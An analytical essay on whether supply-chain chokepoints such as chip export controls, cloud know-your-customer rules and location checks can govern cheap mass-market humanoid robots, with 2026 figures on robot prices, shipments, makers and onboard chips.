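# Governance chokepoints and mass-market robots

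## What a governance chokepoint is and when one works

Governments oversee much of advanced AI through the companies that supply it. A handful of firms design and make the chips that train the largest models, so a government can keep those chips from a particular buyer by ordering the firms to refuse the sale. Robots, however, have begun to be sold more like laptops. In October 2025 Walmart's US website was offering the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, with a limit of six units, according to TechNode's *you can now buy a humanoid robot at walmart* (2025). In April 2026 Unitree put a cheaper humanoid on AliExpress for buyers in the US, Canada, Japan and elsewhere, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree launches humanoid robot global sales on AliExpress* (2026). By early May it also had its own shop on a Beijing shopping street, where customers can watch the robots and order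 on the spot, according to the Beijing government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026). It is less clear whom a government would ask to keep one of these robots from a particular buyer.

Such robots are one kind of embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish it from chatbots, which have no body, and from classical factory robots, which have little autonomy. They reviewed US, EU and UK policy and concluded that existing robot rules are poorly suited to machines that act with high autonomy and keep learning.

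### What governments ask of suppliers

A governance chokepoint is a point in a supply chain with so few actors that controlling them controls access for everyone downstream. The idea draws heavily on the study of sanctions. In *Chokepoints* (2025), a conversation with Anderson, former US sanctions official Edward Fishman defined a chokepoint as a part of the global economy where one state dominates and very few substitutes exist. Heavy economic pressure on a rival once required broad international backing and usually warships. Now, Fishman argued, a US Treasury official can apply it by signing a document, because the world's banks depend on the dollar and US law in effect forces them to act as enforcers.

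In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguished two powers that such a position gives a state, cutting others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). A state can have one without the other. In financial messaging, the US and its allies had both. In internet communications, the US could require the companies at the hubs to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to require them to cut other countries off. So a government needs concentration, legal reach over the firms involved, and institutions that can use that reach. The US has far more legal reach over a chip designer in California than over a robot maker in Hangzhou.

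In remarks published by the Japan Economic Foundation, Farrell also distinguished a chokepoint from an ordinary commodity. If Australia refused to sell coal to China, Farrell said, Chinese businesses would be angry, but they would pay more and find coal elsewhere. A global bank that loses access to dollar clearing has no alternative and can no longer operate as a global bank. Commodity hardware is like coal in this respect because many makers sell interchangeable versions at low prices, so no single seller's refusal keeps a buyer from getting it.

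Compute governance applies the chokepoint idea to AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres used to train and run it. Chip makers and cloud companies are expected to track what they sell or rent out, report the largest users and, in stricter versions, withhold supply. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a seller must establish who a buyer is, and sometimes what the purchase is for, before supplying. Someone still has to decide which sales to refuse. Under licensing, an official makes that decision, because anyone who wants to make, sell or operate something needs permission first. The supplier must then obtain a licence, or check that the buyer holds one. Licensing can work without a chokepoint, as it does for driving, although enforcement is easier there because cars use public roads, where police can stop them.

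### When a supplier can police its customers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make one private party answer for another's misconduct. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, had in mind cases such as lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, and used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions, which in plain words are these:

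1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A chokepoint is hard to make reliable for mass-market goods, because a buyer whom one robot shop turns away can try another, perhaps in another country. A company that needs audited accounts, by contrast, must find a qualified auditor, and all of them face similar penalties. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, which is large for a consumer product because a check aimed at a few wrongdoers applies to every customer.

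Gatekeepers differ in how much they do. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower alerts the authorities to suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer refuses people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone can watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A shop that sells robots in boxes can be at most a bouncer, while a company that runs part of a robot's software from its own servers could be a chaperone for years.

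Legal scholars still disagree about whether gatekeeper liability is worthwhile. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that it makes sense only where adding it to the liability of wrongdoers and their firms deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Showing this requires establishing many conditions, which is difficult. A law requiring robot sellers to screen their customers would face the same burden of proof.

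Zittrain's history is mostly about what regulators do when the gatekeeper disappears. Early internet law relied on companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose software let people swap files directly, but the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software. The newest file-sharing programs often had no central site to shut down. Zittrain expected pressure to shift to software developers, who might have to write programs that someone can recall or modify after a user has obtained them. With robots, the equivalent is a built-in control, a limit that the maker places in a device's hardware or software, such as a no-fly zone in a drone.

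### Why computing power is governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that AI has a chokepoint, based on four properties of large-scale computing. It is detectable because 20,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would draw more than 25 megawatts, and data centres can cover several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others the use of it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML could supply.

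Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same four properties:

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

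These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is easy to follow. People can easily copy data and algorithms once someone has published them, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Even the ratings for computing power have limits, because finding a data centre does not reveal which models it is running.

The argument also covers less than its title suggests, because Sastry and colleagues used "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centres. A robot's processor is an "edge" chip, the kind that runs AI inside everyday devices such as smartphones. Sastry and colleagues did not expect any single actor to control most edge chips, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing out of governance.

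The data-centre chokepoint is also weakening over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires, and adds that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett concludes that this form of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Robots raise a more immediate difficulty because they only have to run a model, not train it. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

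### The five layers of a robot

A control has to sit somewhere in the robot or around it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, lists the parties behind such a robot, including model providers, robot makers, platform operators, system integrators, cloud services and deployers. It argues that all of them should be accountable, not just the final deployer, who is the easiest to blame. These parties' work falls into five layers: body and parts, onboard computer, model, network service and operator.

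The body consists of a frame, motors and gears, a power supply and sensors such as cameras. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that much of this supply chain is already a commodity business, in which many robot makers use off-the-shelf batteries, cameras and microcontrollers. One exception is Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese firm with 80% of the market for the type of precision gears it makes, which looks like a chokepoint. But the gears work the same way for every owner, so a restriction on them could slow robot production in general or deprive one country's makers of parts, without singling out dangerous customers.

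A robot's onboard computer is the processor inside its body that runs its software without a network connection. The computer's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, is a natural place for a maker to build in a control. VerWey reports that ordinary commercial chips have more than enough computing power for most current robots.

A robot's physical actions increasingly depend on an AI model. Older machines follow fixed programs, whereas a robot foundation model learns from varied robot, image and language data and can direct many tasks and several kinds of robot. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, so compute governance offers some control at that stage. After training, control depends largely on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or releases it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download,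 run and alter. VerWey found that developers in the US, China and Europe all say they support open source, at least for now.

Many robots also use network services. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists shared mapping, fleet scheduling and updates to the models robots use to perceive their surroundings. A company that provides these services has an account for each customer and can close it, so this layer is the most like a bank. How much closing an account disrupts a robot depends on the robot's design. According to the same review, a robot must be able to reject remote commands that arrive too late or would be unsafe. A robot that independent can probably keep working, though less well, when the service stops.

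The operator is the person or organisation that puts the robot to work. *ARC* (2026) proposes authorising a specific robot for a specific task at a specific site, based on stated evidence, because being able to do a task is separate from being permitted to do it. A hospital could work within this system because it has a fixed address, a reputation to protect and experience with inspectors, but someone with a robot in a garage has little reason to apply for authorisation.

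### What changes when a robot becomes a commodity

The first effect is more sellers. VerWey cites a count of at least 38 companies with 47 humanoid robots in development. Shenzhen Daily's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'* reports that EngineAI, a Shenzhen firm, priced its compact humanoid to undercut Unitree's G1 and opened a shop with the retailer JD.com. Each new seller is another firm that a rule has to reach and another option for a buyer whom someone else has refused. Price competition also gives sellers a reason to spend as little as possible on screening.

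A know-your-customer (KYC) check covers a robot's first buyer, but robots change hands, and the second owner may never deal with the maker. Other people will build their own robots from general-purpose parts, so there will be no robot seller to check them.

Meanwhile, the installed base (the units already in owners' hands when a rule takes effect) grows. Barnett argues that tracking new chips as they leave a few factories is considerably easier than tracking chips that sellers have already distributed, and that once hardware has spread widely, the spread might be effectively irreversible. The same reasoning applies to robots. They are harder to track than chips because most chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, while an owner can keep a robot switched off in a cupboard.

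Some points of control still remain. Imported robots pass through customs, all robots need spare parts, and a network service can keep a maker connected to a robot long after the sale. How useful these are depends on the specific control and harm.

### Five questions for judging a case

1. How few suppliers are there? The count should include substitutes, second-hand sellers and makers abroad, and should leave out firms that the government in question has no power to command.

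2. Can anyone see evasion? A hidden data centre still needs a great deal of electricity. An altered setting inside one robot may leave no outward trace until the robot does something it should not.

3. Can a supplier refuse bad users without refusing everyone? A cloud company can close one account. A gear maker can only sell or not sell. Where a supplier cannot tell customers apart, the real choice is between a ban and no control, and the innocent majority bears the cost that worried Kraakman.

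4. Can an owner undo the control after the sale? Someone who owns a machine has it in private, for as long as they like. If removing a limit takes rare skill each time, most owners will leave it alone. If one skilled person can remove it and share the result as software, the control is only as strong as its resistance to that person.

5. Does harm need one machine or thousands? Suppose a control stops nine bad buyers in ten. Against a harm that takes thousands of robots it may do very well, because bulk orders stand out and even a shop's six-unit limit gets in the way. Against a harm that takes a single robot, the tenth buyer is enough. The answer can also change as machines improve: VerWey wrote in early 2026 that humanoids still struggled to make their way down a street on their own.

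## AI chips: control over a few suppliers

AI chips are the strongest case for governance chokepoints. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, dominate the early steps in making them, and the most important buyers order chips by the thousand.

### From lithography machines to cloud providers

The AI chip supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned about 71% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

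Design is somewhat less concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied around 60% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest came from chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. Cloud providers, at the end of the chain, rent computing power to others. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those figures cover all kinds of cloud computing, not just AI. All three companies also compete with smaller "neoclouds" that specialise in AI chips.

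The market becomes less concentrated further along the supply chain, but suppliers there know more about the final user. ASML cannot tell which AI developer will use the chips made on its machines, whereas a cloud company has an account for every customer. A government can therefore slow a whole country's chip industry through suppliers like ASML, but to stop a particular developer it has to work through suppliers like cloud companies.

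Neither ASML nor TSMC is American. US power over foreign factories rests partly on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods that foreign firms make with US technology. New regulations that took effect on 19 November 2026 preserved the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

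### US export controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It scores chips on "total processing performance", which combines operations per second with the length of the numbers the chip works on. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the main threshold as 4,800. Some data-centre chips with lower scores also need licences because they pack a lot of performance into a small area.

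US limits on chip sales to China depend on the chip's performance. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from US customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export. Applications to sell stronger chips face a presumption of denial.

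In mid-2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate, so they cannot avoid it by buying through a foreign subsidiary (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In November, BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers in those countries are exempt.

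Before the November regulations, Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new regulations narrow that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H200 scores 15,832 on Nvidia's published figures, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H200s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

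The same regulations formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chips worldwide that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. They also removed an export-control category for model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Morrison Foerster describes a policy that has expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022, always to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. The policy has never been intended to keep capable machines away from dangerous individuals.

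### Smuggling and location checks

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers bring into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one of the best-known estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using public evidence, they estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or a major source of China's computing power.

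Prosecutions give firmer figures, but only for smuggling that is caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or 4% of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a single year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, calls the existence of diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown.

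Leaks on this scale weaken the controls but do not make them pointless, because a frontier developer needs thousands of chips and smuggling makes each batch slower and more expensive to get.

Location checks are the main proposal for catching diverted chips. In a ping-based system, a chip answers a message from a server at a known location. The delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds, for example, means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. CSET concluded that pings backed by physical inspections were the most robust option and would give investigators useful leads at a feasible cost. It also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is resale, so CSET recommended that a single body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes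 hands.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exports of advanced AI chips. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

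The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a checking mechanism and let it choose between location pings, audits and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips before they arrive.

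Without waiting for the law, Nvidia will require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The company announced this days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

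*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes a know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies, modeled on banking. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose computing use passed a high threshold, find out who ultimately owned the business, keep records and report the riskiest cases to the government. Ordinary customers would fall below the threshold, and providers could apply it without inspecting anyone's data because they already track chips and hours for billing.

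In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, large or small, but not their American ones. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind this reporting requirement.

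Export law has since brought back parts of the idea. A Chinese buyer of H200s must now screen its own remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The November limit on remote access also gives data-centre operators a reason to find out where their customers are headquartered. But these checks are about nationality and scale, so a small company in Canada that rents a few chips to run robots would attract no attention under either rule, whatever it meant the robots to do.

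### Who gains when computing becomes more efficient

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examined how long control over computing power can last in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Efficiency rises with better algorithms and with new chips that do more operations per dollar. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished the access effect, where more actors can afford a given capability, from the performance effect, where an actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a more capable model.

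Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the computing it needs falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. If chip prices don't change, training it will cost about $11 million after two years and about $1 million after a little more than four. But a leading developer that still spends $100 million will have nine times as much effective computing power after two years as it had at the start, so it will still be ahead of followers who can by then afford the original capability.

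Pilz, Heim and Brown inferred that large developers will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability. A government that watches those few developers therefore gets some warning before the capability spreads. It can use the time to prepare, perhaps with help from the developers' stronger models. On this view, controls on chips can delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it.

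The time is more useful if better AI helps the defender. In cybersecurity it plausibly does, because a stronger model can find and fix flaws before weaker models exploit them. It is less clear that better AI helps defend against robots. A robot that can already open doors and carry a load remains just as capable when a better one exists, and protecting buildings and people from it takes physical work that software cannot do alone. The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, which may be low for simple physical tasks, because followers can then catch up.

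### The onboard computer

A robot's onboard computer is the most obvious place to extend chip controls. Nvidia's Jetson Thor is a good test because Nvidia designed it for humanoid robots and it is powerful for its class. The developer kit cost $3,499 at its launch in August 2025, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* (2025).

The export score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest score counts. BIS counts speeds without sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in the calculation. Nvidia's advertised speed for the Thor's main module, the T5000, relies on sparsity. That speed is 2,070 trillion operations per second, which at 4 bits would give a score of 8,280. The "dense" speeds (those without sparsity) in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson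 Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) give much lower scores. The table also includes the planned T4000, a cheaper module with preliminary specifications, and the H200 for comparison.

| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |
| Jetson T5000 | 517 | 8 | 4,136 |
| Jetson T4000 | 600 | 4 | 2,400 |
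| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The T5000 scores 4,140, or 86% of the 4,800 threshold. It is exempt from the separate tests for performance per unit of area because it scores below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Without that exemption, it would almost certainly be controlled, because at its score those tests cover any chip smaller than about 2,590 square millimetres, which is several times the size of a large processor. The T5000 therefore escapes this control because of its market as well as its speed. Other US rules, such as embargoes, can still block a sale.

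A successor only 16% faster would reach the threshold. But the entry allows licence exceptions for chips outside data centres, so a faster robot computer might not need an individual licence for each sale.

There is a case for the US trying to turn onboard computers into a chokepoint by lowering the threshold. Nvidia is subject to US law and sells the Thor through authorised distributors. Many developers have built their robots around its software, so switching to another supplier would take time. A licence requirement could slow makers of advanced humanoids in a particular country for a while, much as the data-centre controls have slowed Chinese AI developers.

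Chip controls would do much less to keep robots from dangerous individuals. A threshold of 2,400, low enough to cover the T4000, would also cover gaming hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which scores about 3,600 by the same method. Qualcomm and several Chinese firms sell competing robot processors. VerWey found that weaker chips are enough for most current robots. In Maheshwari's tests, the robot foundation model GR00T N1 ran on Nvidia's previous robot computer, the Jetson AGX Orin, at about 40% of its speed on the Thor. A rule covering only new chips would not affect the Orins already in use.

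Detection is also harder. The Thor draws at most 130 watts, about as much as a powerful laptop, so its electricity use would not reveal it. Location checks would not help much, because consumer robots are expected to be in ordinary houses and their location doesn't show what their owners intend to do with them.

### The computing behind a robot model

Compute governance might still affect a robot through the training of its model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents.

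GR00T N1, which Nvidia published in March 2025 as an open model for humanoid robots, falls far short. Nvidia reported that pretraining its 2-billion-parameter version took roughly 50,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives an upper limit:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

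Training runs typically reach about 40% of a chip's maximum speed, which would put the total at about 7 × 10^22 operations. GR00T N1 also builds on a language model called SmolLM2, whose own training belongs in a cumulative count. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (word fragments). At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that adds about 1.1 × 10^23. Even with the upper limit for the robot training, the sum is about 2.9 × 10^23, or one thirty-fourth of the EU threshold. The estimate leaves out the model's image-processing component and the computing that Nvidia used to generate training data, but these would have to total more than 30 times that sum to reach the threshold.

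The training was also cheap by the standards of frontier AI. Renting the H100s at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost $100,000 to $150,000, which a small company could afford. That excludes the cost of data, staff and failed attempts.

The new US limit on remote access is closer to this scale, but a company can easily stay under it. Nvidia reported using up to 1,024 chips at once for one model. That many H100s, which have the same score as H200s, would total about 16 million points, above the limit of 12 million. A Chinese robot company that rented 500 H100s from a data centre with no other Chinese customers would use about 8 million points and could do 50,000 chip-hours of work in just over four days. The limit applies to how much computing power a data centre provides, so a company can stay under it by training a small model on fewer chips for longer.

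GR00T N1 is an early and fairly small robot model, and later ones may be much larger. The training compute of a robot model built on a frontier model may also include the compute used to train the frontier model. Google DeepMind, for instance, built Gemini Robotics on its general-purpose Gemini 2.0. Rules for the largest models can therefore affect some robots by applying to the general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to control a robot.

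### Where chip control stops

Controls on data-centre chips affect who can train the largest AI models and help limit how many companies can run them at scale. If a robot depends on one of those companies' servers for planning, the company can cut off the robot's most capable software by suspending the customer's account. This works even after the robot changes owners, provided the new owner also needs an account.

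These controls don't cover a robot that runs a modest model on its own computer. Its chip is below the export threshold, its model was trained with too little computing to trigger the EU's extra duties, and no cloud provider is involved once the software is installed. A developer can also move a robot's model from the cloud to the robot. In June 2025, for example, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its robot model that runs on the robot and needs no network connection.

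## Cheap robots: prices, parts and software that owners can change

If a robot runs its own model, any control has to come through the firms that make robots, supply their parts or maintain them. The robot market has changed quickly since 2025. Small humanoids and four-legged robots now cost about as much as a good laptop or a used car, though most humanoids sold still cost much more.

### Prices in 2026

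Unitree's R1, a 25 kg humanoid, launched at $5,900 in mid-2025, as Culverhouse reported in *VIDEOS* (2025). By March 2026 the price was $4,900, according to Ingold's *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026). Unitree's online shop has since listed it at $4,500, plus $300 to $1,200 for shipping and any customs duties.

In China, Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reported that Unitree had cut the starting price from 39,900 yuan ($5,800) to 29,900 yuan. The lower price is for a simpler robot. Wang (2026), in *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元*, lists the R1 Air at 29,900 yuan and the standard R1 at 39,900 yuan.

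Two small rivals, the Noetix Bumi and the Booster K1, cost about the same or less. *Humanoidni roboti u Kini sve jeftiniji* (2026), a Serbian report based on China Daily's coverage, gives their prices and that of a more expensive industrial humanoid, the Astribot T1. Prices for EngineAI's PM01 and for two other Unitree robots come from the early 2025 news item *Humanoid Robot Price Break* and the reseller Robotics Center.

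| Robot | Type | Starting price |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | Small humanoid | €1,280 |
| Unitree Go2 | Quadruped | $3,790 from a reseller |
| Booster K1 | Small humanoid | €3,820 |
| Unitree R1 | Small humanoid | $4,500 |
| Astribot T1 | Industrial humanoid | €11,500 |
| Unitree G1 | Mid-sized humanoid | $13,500 from a reseller |
| EngineAI PM01 | Mid-sized humanoid | $13,700 in early 2025 |

Unitree's own starting price for the Go2 is lower still, at about $1,600.

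The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The 2026 average is more than six times the price of an R1. Older machines are losing value fast. Ni (2026), in *人形机器人价格大降价*, describes clearance sales of humanoids that had cost nearly a million yuan a year earlier, when buyers had to join a waiting list.

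### Makers and shipments

Nobody has an exact count of the humanoids sold. Omdia counted more than 13,000 for 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gave a higher figure, and IDC's was higher still, as Tarre reported in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares several, including one from a Chinese industry alliance that puts Chinese makers' shipments alone above most global estimates.

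| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | More than 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | About 16,000 | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | – | More than 30,000 |

By any of these counts, makers shipped more humanoids in six months than Omdia or Counterpoint recorded for all of 2025. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

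Almost all of these robots are Chinese. IDC attributes 95% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to Chinese makers, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a slightly higher share. The six largest brands of 2025 in Omdia's data all came from China, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The American firms Tesla and Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred robots that year.

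A few Chinese makers dominate. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that AgiBot had 43% of the world market in the first half of the year and Unitree 31%. In the third quarter their combined share fell from about 74% to 55%, mainly because a third Chinese firm, UBTECH, grew to almost 20%. The top five makers still had about 85%.

This works as a chokepoint only for large orders, because someone who wants a thousand robots has few suppliers to choose from. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 humanoid makers in the country and warned that too many were building similar products. A buyer who wants a single robot can go to any of the small firms, which have a strong incentive to take the order.

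China's government is also the only one with legal reach over most of these makers. It could require a licence for every humanoid exported. The volume would be manageable, because Chinese customers bought about 78% of the robots in IDC's count, leaving roughly 5,500 for the rest of the world in six months. But China has a commercial reason not to be strict. Foreign sales have brought in more than 40% of Unitree's revenue in each recent reporting period, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026).

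### What the robots can do

Where robots work is better evidence of their abilities than their makers' videos. In April 2026 IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. For data collection, people typically steer robots through tasks to produce training examples for AI models. Many other humanoids have equally modest jobs. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) gives the example of sitting at a reception desk and waving at visitors.

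Few robots do practical work yet, but the number is growing. Counterpoint attributes 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together roughly 4,000 robots worldwide. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said the industrial and logistics projects were still mostly experimental. Service work is further along. Robots from the Chinese firm Galbot have moved from trials to regular operation in pharmacies, and AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year.

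Makers have published respectable factory results, but only for a narrow range of work. Figure AI reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, all in the same task. Michael Tam of UBTECH told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only in certain jobs, such as stacking boxes. VerWey found that robots did best when designed and trained for a single task, and that humanoids could not handle work requiring dexterity.

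A capable robot in late 2026 can therefore walk across ordinary floors, carry a light load and repeat a task that someone has trained it to do in a familiar place. It is not reliable for unfamiliar manual work in an unfamiliar building. The cheapest models can do less. The basic R1 has no working fingers and runs for about an hour on a charge.

These limits aren't very reassuring, for two reasons. A person can steer a robot remotely, so it may not need much intelligence of its own to do harm. And some of the limits are in software, which can improve after the sale. A robot with adequate arms and hands could learn new tasks from a better model, although a software update can't add fingers or a bigger battery to the R1.

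### What the parts cost

Most of a humanoid's moving parts are actuators, which drive its joints and combine a motor with gears and, usually, position sensors. VerWey lists 20 to 30 or more actuators in a typical humanoid, along with a battery pack of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, two to four depth cameras and often more than one computer. Published cost breakdowns usually attribute around half of the total to actuators. Hands are another major expense because each one needs several small motors and sensors.

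Retail prices give a rough check on these proportions:

- **Arms:** Unitree sells a seven-jointed arm from 9,900 yuan, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026). That is a third of the price of a complete R1 Air.
- **Hands:** In early 2025 a G1 cost $16,000 with three-fingered hands and $21,000 with five-fingered ones, so the better hands added $5,000.
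- **Computer:** Nvidia's $3,499 Jetson Thor kit costs more than three-quarters as much as an entire R1. A robot at that price has to use a cheaper processor.

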